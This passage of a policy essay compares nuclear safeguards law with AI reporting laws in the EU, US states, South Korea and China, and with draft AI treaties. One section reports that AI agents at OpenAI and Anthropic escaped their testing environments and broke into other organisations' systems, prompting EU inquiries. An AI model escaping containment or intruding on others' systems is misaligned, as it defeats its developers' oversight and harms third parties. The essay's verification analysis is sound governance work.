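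The model regulation starts by requiring a company to have a licence before it may hold nuclear material. Because the company needs the licence and can lose it, the authority has leverage before anything goes wrong. This requirement applies to nuclear material in general, whereas the British chemical law requires licences only for Schedule 1 chemicals. Further articles cover the operator's records, regular accounting reports, special reports for unusual events, advance notice of certain transfers, and help for inspectors. The guide also advises on national inspections, enforcement, and keeping the authority independent of the companies it supervises.

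None of the model regulation's 29 articles has a heading about penalties, probably because in most countries a regulator cannot create crimes, or give its own officials the power to enter private premises, without an act of the legislature. A state that adopted only the model regulation might therefore have detailed duties and no means of enforcing them. It also needs a statute that lets officials enter premises, inspect records, and fine or prosecute a company that breaks the rules, and an office with enough staff and independence to use those powers.

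In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation regulates the operators and, according to its *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*, also ensures that the country meets its international obligations. Its main instrument is a set of 2019 regulations that place duties on all holders of civil nuclear material.

### Companies that have never touched uranium

An accounting system can only track material that someone has entered in it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been working on nuclear weapons in secret while the IAEA was checking its declared material. The IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol, which states have been adopting since 1997. It widens what a state must declare and where inspectors may go. A later section covers how the IAEA searches for hidden activities. The new declarations matter here because they bring in companies that previously had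 no reason to deal with a nuclear regulator.

A state with an Additional Protocol must declare the manufacture of listed equipment, including rotor tubes for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. An engineering firm may make these tubes without holding any uranium. It has no nuclear licence, so the authority cannot impose reporting duties on it through licence conditions and may not know it exists. The state must find the firm and pass a law requiring it to report where it makes the tubes and on what scale. The IAEA's model regulation has one article for this kind of manufacturing and another for research.

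The rules on declaring research depend on whether the state is involved. A state must declare any research related to the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorises, controls or carries out, even if no nuclear material is involved. If a private company does such research on its own account, the Protocol covers only a few sensitive fields, such as enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, and the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information. The negotiators evidently thought that most research worth monitoring would involve a government. South Korea's first declaration under the Protocol, in 2004, led it to disclose enrichment experiments at a state laboratory.

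The assumption would be wrong for AI, because private companies do most of the leading research. Under an AI treaty that copied the Protocol, states would have to report fully on the modest work in government laboratories but only make a reasonable effort to report on everything else. An AI treaty would need to place the stricter duty on private research, or at least apply the same duty to both. The rule on equipment would transfer more easily, since relatively few companies make advanced accelerators and a government can identify them.

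Inspectors check these wider declarations through complementary access, which means visits to places outside routine inspection. The IAEA normally gives 24 hours' notice, but only two hours if its inspectors are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there. It must not check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and needs a reason for each visit, such as resolving an inconsistency or making sure that a site has no undeclared material. Inspectors may therefore never visit an engineering firm that makes rotor tubes.

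### The American Act of 2006

The United States is one of five countries that the Treaty accepts as nuclear-weapon states, along with China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom. The Treaty does not require these states to accept safeguards, but all five do so voluntarily. Each offers a list of facilities, the IAEA chooses which of them to check, and the state can withdraw material from safeguards. This is a problem for using nuclear safeguards as a model for AI, because the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and neither country has ever been subject to the full system.

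The United States nevertheless signed an Additional Protocol in 1998. When the U.S. Congress (2006) passed the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act, it noted that joining was "completely voluntary" and would set an example to others. Much of the Act follows the chemical weapons statute, including the owner's right to refuse consent, the ban on bringing along environmental and workplace-safety officials, and the protection of research data. A 2008 executive order, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation*, makes the Commerce Department responsible for obtaining and executing warrants for the places it regulates.

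The warrant rules are more favourable to inspectors than those for a challenge inspection under the chemical statute. An administrative warrant is enough for any complementary access, and the judge must issue it promptly if the government's sworn statement covers the required points. Among other things, the government must state either that the IAEA chose the place under a general plan with neutral criteria, or that there is probable cause to believe that information the company had to report is "incorrect or incomplete" and that the place contains evidence of this.

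Suppose the IAEA suspects that a machine shop in Pennsylvania makes rotor tubes and has not declared them. The shop is not on any list, so a neutral plan would not have selected it, and the government needs probable cause. If the IAEA has only an odd-looking trade record, a judge may refuse a warrant, and the inspectors cannot enter. The Act thus makes it fairly hard to visit undeclared companies, though easy to visit declared ones. It does name an incomplete report as grounds for a search.

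For visits at two hours' notice, the government may enter without consent or a warrant to the extent the Fourth Amendment allows, which a court would have to decide. Such a clause would be valuable in an AI law because developers would have only two hours to delete training logs, far less than the roughly 42 hours the Ohio chemical company would have.

Congress also raised the penalties. Wilfully refusing to file a report or keep records can bring a $25,000 penalty, five times the original figure in the chemical statute, and each day of obstructing a visit counts as a separate violation. The maximum prison term for obstruction or failing to report is five years instead of one. This matches the maximum for a false statement to the federal government, so withholding a report no longer carries a shorter maximum sentence than lying in one. The Act still has no separate offence of false reporting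 and punishes only wilful conduct. A district court can also order a company to do anything that the Act or the Protocol requires.

The American Protocol also has a national security exclusion, which parties without nuclear weapons do not get. The United States does not declare places, information or activities "of direct national security significance" or give inspectors access to them. The Act applies this exclusion to current and former sites of the Defense and Energy Departments and bars the IAEA from all classified information. Under the U.S. Code's provisions on access, no visit may take place without the government's authorisation. Outsiders cannot check whether the government uses the exclusion sparingly, because it does not have to list what it has left out.

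Congress tightly restricted environmental sampling, in which inspectors swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material, which can reveal unrecorded work. Before the IAEA may take such samples at an American site, the president must determine and report to Congress that the sampling is necessary to improve the detection of secret activities in a country without nuclear weapons, and that it will not expose anything of direct national security significance. The Act adds that "setting a good example" does not meet the first condition. It is hard to see what would, although the president could perhaps argue that inspectors needed to test a new method.

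These exemptions do limited harm to the nuclear Treaty, which already allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. Similar exemptions would do more harm to an AI treaty that limited the training of models by every party. They could cover a developer that trains models for the armed forces, and a government could avoid verification of an awkward project by giving it a military purpose or classifying it.

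### Euratom: inspectors who can sanction a company

Under both American statutes, the government acts as an intermediary between the international inspectors and the company. The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, removes national governments from that role in the member states of the European Union. Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, operators send their accounts directly to the European Commission, which has its own inspectors and reports to the IAEA through the same portal that national governments use.

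Article 81 of the Treaty gives the Commission's inspectors access at all times to the places, data and people they need. If a company refuses, the Commission asks the president of the European Court of Justice for an order. In urgent cases it can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. If a company breaks the rules, Article 83 allows the Commission to issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical assistance, put the company under an outside administrator for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. The article refers to infringement and does not mention intent, so the Commission, unlike an American prosecutor, need not prove what anyone at the company knew.

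In August 1990, the Commission imposed the third of these sanctions, administration, on Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a company that made reactor fuel at Lingen in north-western Germany (Decision 90/413/Euratom). The company had apparently shipped uranium to the United States by mistake, without recording or announcing the export. It challenged the decision before the Court of Justice (Case C-308/90) and lost in 1993.

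Having to hand over its management is more serious for a company than a $25,000 fine, and a wealthy AI developer would probably take the threat seriously too. The threat also came from an institution that had less reason than the German government to protect a German employer. Germany still had a role, however. The Commission and the government concerned must agree on the administrator, and the Commission has no police, so it relies on the member state if a company physically keeps inspectors out. Euratom safeguards also exclude material that a member state has set aside for defence, which matters mainly in France.

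A government outside the European Union that doubts Europe's honesty will see the Commission, which runs Euratom's inspections, much as it would see a national authority. The IAEA therefore still verifies the accounts and sends its own inspectors. Direct powers over companies help most where the members of a group worry about one another. A group of allied countries could set up a body with such powers for AI, but the United States and China would be unlikely to let one replace the management of their developers.

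Britain lost the Euratom arrangement when it left the European Union and had to write the 2019 regulations to replace it. A 2023 review found parts of the regulations that could be improved, and the UK government has since proposed changes to clarify what operators must do and bring the rules closer to the IAEA's. Britain needed to revise its rules despite decades of experience with nuclear material, so a country writing its first law on AI declarations should probably expect to do the same.

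### Where national authorities fall short

After half a century of nuclear safeguards, many national authorities still implement them badly. According to the most detailed account of these problems, the IAEA's safeguards report for 2019 (IAEA 2020), the authorities in 20 states with at least one nuclear facility had little ability to check operators' figures before sending them on. Even an honest government in this position can submit an inaccurate declaration, because it relies on what the companies choose to report.

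At 21 accounting areas, measurements were biased or of low quality, or the bookkeeping was bad, and the figures for unaccounted-for material or related quantities were statistically significant. The IAEA found no sign that anyone had diverted material there. Measurement or bookkeeping errors could also explain the fuel plant's three-year gap of 9 kg, but poor measurements would also make theft harder to detect.

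In about a quarter of states, including ten with nuclear facilities, laws and regulations did not cover everything that safeguards require. Some states had no safeguards authority, and others had one that lacked legal powers, money, technical skill or independence from the operators. The IAEA's report for 2012 had described the same problems in nearly the same words. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) quoted that passage and called the problem long-running. Seven years later the IAEA still saw "only modest improvements".

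In every year from 2013 to 2019, more than 30% of the states with an Additional Protocol in force submitted their declarations late or not at all. In 2019, 23 states submitted none, and 16 of those had never submitted an initial declaration. Nearly all of the 23 have little or no nuclear material, so their missing declarations are less worrying than the very late ones from five states with nuclear facilities.

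Inspectors also had trouble getting access. Three states kept them out of parts of declared facilities, saying there was no nuclear material there, which was the claim the inspectors wanted to check. One of these disputes ended during the year. About a tenth of states caused problems over visas, and about a fifth restricted or delayed the IAEA's choice of inspectors. A government can slow an inspection without refusing it, for example by losing a visa application, and nobody can easily prove that it did so on purpose.

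When it reports these failures, the IAEA mostly gives the number of states but not their names. The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2013 that the agency should identify states that deliberately delay access or sampling without good reason. Naming states would give other parties information they could act on and might shame a careless government into hiring staff. It might also make governments less willing to discuss their problems with the IAEA. The Endowment's argument outweighs that concern when the delay is deliberate, because a state that stalls on purpose is not asking for help.

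The IAEA judged that none of the 2019 problems pointed to a proliferation concern. It has since expanded its training and help to national authorities, but in its 2025 report it still says that the effectiveness of safeguards depends "to a large extent" on national and regional accounting systems.

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, took nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 cameras, bought more than 2,800 satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The conclusions it can draw from this work vary a great deal from state to state.

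The IAEA's strongest finding, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful use. This implies that the state's declaration is complete as well as correct, and the IAEA draws the conclusion only for states with an Additional Protocol. It did so for 69 states in 2019 and 75 in 2025. For another 63 states with a protocol, the evaluation was still under way at the time of the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). In such cases, the IAEA normally concludes only that the material the state has declared remained in peaceful use. For 2025, it could not conclude even this about material previously declared at several facilities in Iran, because Iran did not let it check.

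## What existing AI laws can compel from developers

Several governments now have laws for collecting information from AI developers as well as from nuclear operators, but the AI information goes to their own regulators, not to a treaty body. How useful these laws would be to a treaty depends on who must report, what they must report and to whom, the penalties for lying, and whether the government may share the information with another government or an international body.

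A hypothetical case makes the laws easier to compare. A San Francisco developer with annual revenue of $20 billion trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP but claims to have used only 9 × 10²⁵. It sells the model in the United States, Europe and South Korea.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) on the European market, wherever the company is based. Article 53 requires the company to document how it trained and tested the model. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the computing used for training. The company has to give these documents to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement unit, only on request, so the duty is closer to record-keeping than to a declaration.

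The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers who know they are developing such a model must tell the Commission without being asked, as the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains. Article 55 also requires them to test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

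The false figure of 9 × 10²⁵ is still above the European threshold, so the San Francisco developer would gain little by reporting it and would risk a large fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that answers a request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. The same ceiling applies to breaches of the Act's other rules for these models, which presumably covers a false figure that nobody had requested. Unlike the American chemical and nuclear penalties, the fine also covers negligence, so a developer that never checked its own numbers could still be fined. Under *Article 91*, on requests for information, a company remains responsible for what its lawyers send on its behalf. Neither article provides for prison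 sentences.

If the documents are not enough, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand the model's source code, its weights and access to its hosting infrastructure, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and prepare for them.

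Access of this kind could go some way towards exposing the false figure. A common rule of thumb puts the computing for a standard training run at six times the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Evaluators with the weights can count the parameters. If there are a trillion, the true figure implies 50 trillion tokens and the false one 15 trillion:

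6 × 10¹² × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁶

6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵

The evaluators would then have to rely on the developer's records to find out how much data it used. Articles 91 to 93 give them no right to visit an office or data centre without warning. Each request for information or access comes with a stated purpose and a deadline, and a developer that wanted to hide something would probably have much longer than the 42 hours the Ohio chemical company had.

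Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It has five years from the end of the offending conduct to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation restarts the five-year period, but the total is normally capped at ten years, so someone who reveals an old training run may do so too late for the Commission to fine the company.

### The first use of the European powers

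The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients.

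The harder test came from two incidents in the summer, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their practices since. By early December it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against both, which could open that month or in January, although a spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

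Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and it also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Both incidents happened during testing. The Commission seems to hold that a developer which lets agents escape has failed to assess its risks properly, even if the failure happened in-house. The duty to notify partly supports this reading, since it applies while a model is still in development. But it does little to cover models that a developer trains and never means to sell, which a treaty on AI development would also have to cover.

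So far the Commission has mostly asked companies questions and read their answers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, such as those about computing use.

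If the Commission did establish the true figure, it could share it abroad only within limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* reproduces the confidentiality rules, which allow the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have agreed to protect it. The rules don't mention international bodies. The same open letter backs a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and sending company data to such a board would probably need a new legal basis. The article also requires authorities to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. This is sensible protection for a company, but it may leave a treaty inspector unable to compare this year's declaration with one from four years ago.

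### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these larger companies to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. They are the closest thing in the law to a treaty declaration, because they cover models the public never sees.

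California has no form on which developers report how much computing they used. If the San Francisco company counted its run as below 10²⁶ FLOP, it would treat the model as outside the law and send nothing. The ban on false statements would not help the state much, since it covers only statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk, and whether a large developer follows its own framework. It also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The state would have a better case that the company failed to publish or send the required documents. The maximum penalty for either kind of violation is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. The European maximum for this company is 600 times as high.

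California also does not send inspectors to check compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies for enforcement on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does ban retaliation against covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. The legislature removed contractors from this protection, although the person who runs a developer's rented computers may well be a contractor.

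New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it close to the Californian law, with the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. Unlike the Californian law, it also creates a register of large developers. Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, it must file a statement with the Department of Financial Services giving its identity, contact details and, if it is privately held, its owners, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. It must also report critical safety incidents to the department within 72 hours and contribute to the department's costs.

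The register should tell officials which companies to watch, but New York's penalty for failing to file is oddly low compared with its penalties for false statements. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first false statement and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). Failing to file the register statement costs $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). A developer that stayed off the register for a year would owe $365,000, little more than a third of the maximum for a first false statement. The American chemical statute has much the same flaw.

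California's law lets officials share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. It does not provide for foreign recipients, and New York's law seems not to either. Under the US Constitution, a state also needs the consent of Congress to make an agreement with a foreign power, so California could not promise a treaty body regular reports on its own.

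### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

No federal statute appears to have displaced these laws by early December 2026. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override them. His order could not override a state statute by itself. That takes an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. Congress had considered blocking state AI laws twice in 2025 and declined both times, first by a Senate vote of 99 to 1.

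The state laws themselves allow a milder kind of displacement. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that New York's new office may accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports. California has a similar clause. For now there is little federal law to accept. In September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year could bring a penalty of about $91 million, far above anything in the state laws. Mills's account does not specify how the bill would affect those laws.

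### The reporting rule that never took effect

The United States came closest to compulsory declarations about AI training in 2023. That October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industries that matter to national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training, or intending to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. Companies had to report their training activities, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of their safety tests.

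Anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its location and computing power. This second report would have been valuable to a verifier. Suppose the San Francisco developer rented a cluster with exactly that maximum and achieved 40% of it, a plausible rate. Its true run would have taken about 87 days, but the run it declared would have taken only 26. An official who knew the cluster's computing power and saw from the owner's billing records that the developer had rented it for three months would have reason to ask how the developer used the other two months.

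In September 2024 BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that also collects chemical declarations, proposed a rule to put the reports on a regular schedule. Every quarter, companies would notify BIS of training runs above the threshold and clusters they had acquired, including any planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the companies would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to apply to no more than about 15 companies. Notice of planned runs, like the forecasts that chemical plants file, would have let officials ask about a run before it ended.

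Under the Defense Production Act, a company that wilfully refused to report would have faced a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison for those responsible. Lying would have fallen under the general false-statement law, which carries up to five years in prison. The Act protects confidential information unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence, so the government could hardly have shared the reported figures routinely with a treaty body.

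Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the proposed rule never took effect. Critics had already objected that Congress meant the Defense Production Act for military production, not for regulating AI, and a court might have agreed. In any case, another government could not have relied for long on a reporting duty that a new president could end with a signature.

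### Training data, in public and in court

Two of the laws require developers to tell the public about their training data. The EU's template for this public summary requires a developer to publish a list of the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the summary's purpose as transparency and helping people exercise their rights, particularly over copyright and personal data. The summary was not designed to verify the size of a training run. The template asks for the amount of text only in broad bands, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens", so the San Francisco developer could tick that box whether it had used 15 trillion tokens or 50 trillion.

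Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required a similar notice from anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians. The notice must be posted on the developer's website and cover 12 points, including where the training data came from, whether any of it is under copyright, when it was collected and, in general ranges, how much there is. The law creates no office to receive the notices and sets no penalty for a false one. The attorney general would probably have to enforce it through California's general law against unfair business practices.

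A lawsuit has established far more about one company's data than either kind of notice is likely to. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company in 2024 for copying their books, and the rules of civil procedure let them demand internal documents and question employees under oath. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. He ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. Domestic law can therefore force a developer to disclose facts about training when an opposing party pursues them. The authors had standing to sue because they owned copyrights, and the prospect of compensation gave them and their lawyers a reason to continue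 the case. A foreign government that doubts a training figure has no comparable claim to bring in an American court and no damages to win there.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to companies whose systems took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train and meet further criteria. These companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative.

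The San Francisco developer's false figure would put it below the threshold, as in California. But if the ministry suspects a violation, it may send officials into a company's business premises to examine its books and documents, a power that neither the Commission nor the American states have under the laws described above. This power is less useful against a foreign developer, whose Seoul office may contain little more than a sales team.

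The penalties are very small. The highest administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The Act does not list a false safety report among the violations that can be fined directly, so the ministry would first have to order the company to correct the problem and could then fine it for disobeying. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act does not expressly provide for sending company reports to foreign governments or international bodies, and it excludes AI used only for national defence or security.

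### China

China regulates AI services mainly through filing requirements. Under rules from 2022 and 2023, a company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator can also inspect the company and require it to explain the source, scale and types of its training data and how its algorithms work. In practice, a chatbot needs approval before its public release, which gives officials leverage similar to what nuclear licensing provides.

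The Chinese rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI but do not offer it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover models used only internally. The European rules may not cover them either. The Chinese rules also set no compute threshold, so a developer that wanted to understate its training run by two thirds might never be asked for the figure. If a developer obtained its filing through false documents or concealment, the regulator could revoke the filing and issue a warning. In serious cases, it could also fine the developer up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and order it to suspend updates. For a company with a popular chatbot, losing the filing would matter much more than the fine.

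China is also the only one of these jurisdictions with a law that specifically restricts what a company itself may tell foreign authorities. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without official approval. The law does not obviously cover treaty inspectors, but a cautious company would ask permission before showing them a training log, so a treaty would need to settle in advance whether companies need approval.

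These rules may soon change. On 3 November 2026 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news outlet ifeng. Standards that covered the whole life cycle would have to include training, where the current filing rules are weakest. The announcement leaves open whether developers would have to declare their training runs and how false declarations would be penalized.

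The table compares the six laws.

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | Maximum cost of a false statement | May the information go abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | Training records on request; notice of models above 10²⁵ FLOP; serious incidents; summary of training data | AI Office; the summary is public | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | To foreign regulators that have agreed to keep it confidential; no mention of international bodies |
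| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, model reports, incidents, summaries of risk from internal use | Public; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, for statements about catastrophic risk or compliance | No provision |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Summary of training data | Public | None in the law itself | Already public |
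| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Identity and owners, safety framework, incidents | Department of Financial Services; the framework is public | $1 million, then $3 million | Apparently no provision |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Companies whose systems reach 10²⁶ FLOP and meet further criteria | Results of risk assessment and reduction | Ministry of Science and ICT | No direct fine; 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order | No express provision |
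| China's filing rules | Providers of public AI services that can influence opinion | Security assessment and algorithm filing; training data on inspection | Cyberspace Administration | Loss of the filing and 100,000 yuan | Companies need approval to give data to foreign courts or law enforcement |

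## What a law implementing an AI treaty would have to say

None of the six AI laws compared above implements a treaty, and the AI treaties drafted so far contain little about the national laws that parties would need.

### What the published proposals leave out

The fullest published text of an AI treaty is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to destroy humanity. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new international agency in advance. Each party would also have to register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips.

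The draft bars parties from letting any entity in their jurisdiction break the training limits, but mostly does not specify how to prevent it. Only the article on restricted research requires each party to set up or empower a domestic agency and pass laws with penalties. The article on whistleblowers lists "falsification of declarations" among the violations that people may report, but no article requires a party to make falsification an offence. If a company gave its government a false chip count, the state could be in breach of the treaty and have no law under which to punish the company.

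Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a similar agreement led by the United States and China. In the main text, they expect verification to rely on "a combination of existing and new authorities" and suggest defining new powers narrowly to prevent abuse.

Three studies of verification methods deliberately leave out national implementing legislation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that governments will play a major role in AI development and leaves a specific analysis of domestic regulation to later work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) distinguishes direct verification by another state or an international body from indirect verification through a national regulator,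 but does not explore the choice between them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a government could constrain companies in its territory, but does not examine who should carry out the checks or how to punish violators.

These omissions are reasonable because the three studies were about whether one state could catch another that was determined to cheat, and domestic law is little help against such a state. But a government that intends to comply still has to get the facts from its companies, and none of the three studies explains how.

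Two national bills come closer. Neither implements a treaty, but both contain clauses that an implementing law could borrow. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain and monitor the supply of computing power. The campaign group wrote it with a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, as a first step towards an international agreement, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons notes. The government will not back it but is considering narrower measures, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill that would ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level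 AI department, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

### Who counts as a developer

The California and New York laws put most of their duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies, but it would also exempt a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing. Because a treaty would apply to what a company trains, its implementing law should probably cover anyone who orders, carries out or hosts a training run above the threshold, regardless of revenue.

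If the law also covers the company hosting a developer's computers, officials have a second source of information. The British bill relies on this approach. The government could designate companies that supply computing power, which would then have to keep a register of their customers, how much computing power each one received and, as far as the supplier knew, what it was for. A developer that wanted to hide a run on rented computers would then need its supplier to lie too. The objection is that cloud companies would have to ask customers about their business and would hold a list of every customer's activities, which a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would want.

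The law should also treat a group of companies as one developer. Otherwise a parent company could split the work among three subsidiaries and report nothing.

### The compute threshold

A lower threshold catches more dangerous work, but also far more harmless work. A cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of its maximum speed would reach the draft treaty's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. At $2 per accelerator-hour, that would cost about $14,000, so a university group could easily have to report a run. The same cluster would need five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, which helps explain why the draft allows clusters of this size outside monitored sites. The US Commerce Department expected its proposed reporting rule, which had a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, to cover no more than about 15 companies.

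The law should count all the training that went into a model towards the threshold. Otherwise, a developer could train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, pause, and then train it with another 6 × 10²⁵, keeping each run below the 10²⁶ threshold even though the total is above it. The draft treaty adds a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training (further training of an existing model).

Any threshold the legislature sets will soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continues, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a law with its original threshold would not cover it. Chemical weapons law is no guide here, because making mustard gas takes as much thiodiglycol as it did in 1997. Progress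 can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed roughly sevenfold by itself.

Writing a threshold into the statute gives companies certainty and keeps the decision with elected legislators. A clause that adopts whatever threshold a treaty body sets, as the American duty to report chemicals can, lets the law change faster but is riskier. Under the draft treaty, the head of the international agency could change a threshold immediately for 30 days in an emergency, so a national law tied to that threshold could suddenly make a lawful training run a crime. American courts might also refuse to enforce such a clause. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, were not binding law in the United States.

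As a workable compromise, the statute could cut the threshold to a third of its previous level every year unless the national authority published reasons for a different figure. The threshold would then not go out of date just because officials failed to act, and they would have to justify publicly any decision to leave it unchanged. Developers with runs under way would get a few weeks to declare them.

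A legislature could also define covered models by what they can do. The British bill partly does this, with a list of "precursor skills" that includes hacking and manipulating people. Capability is closer to what worries people, but a developer learns it only during or after training, and experts can dispute the findings. FLOP is the better measure for a declaration due before a training run starts.

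### The national authority

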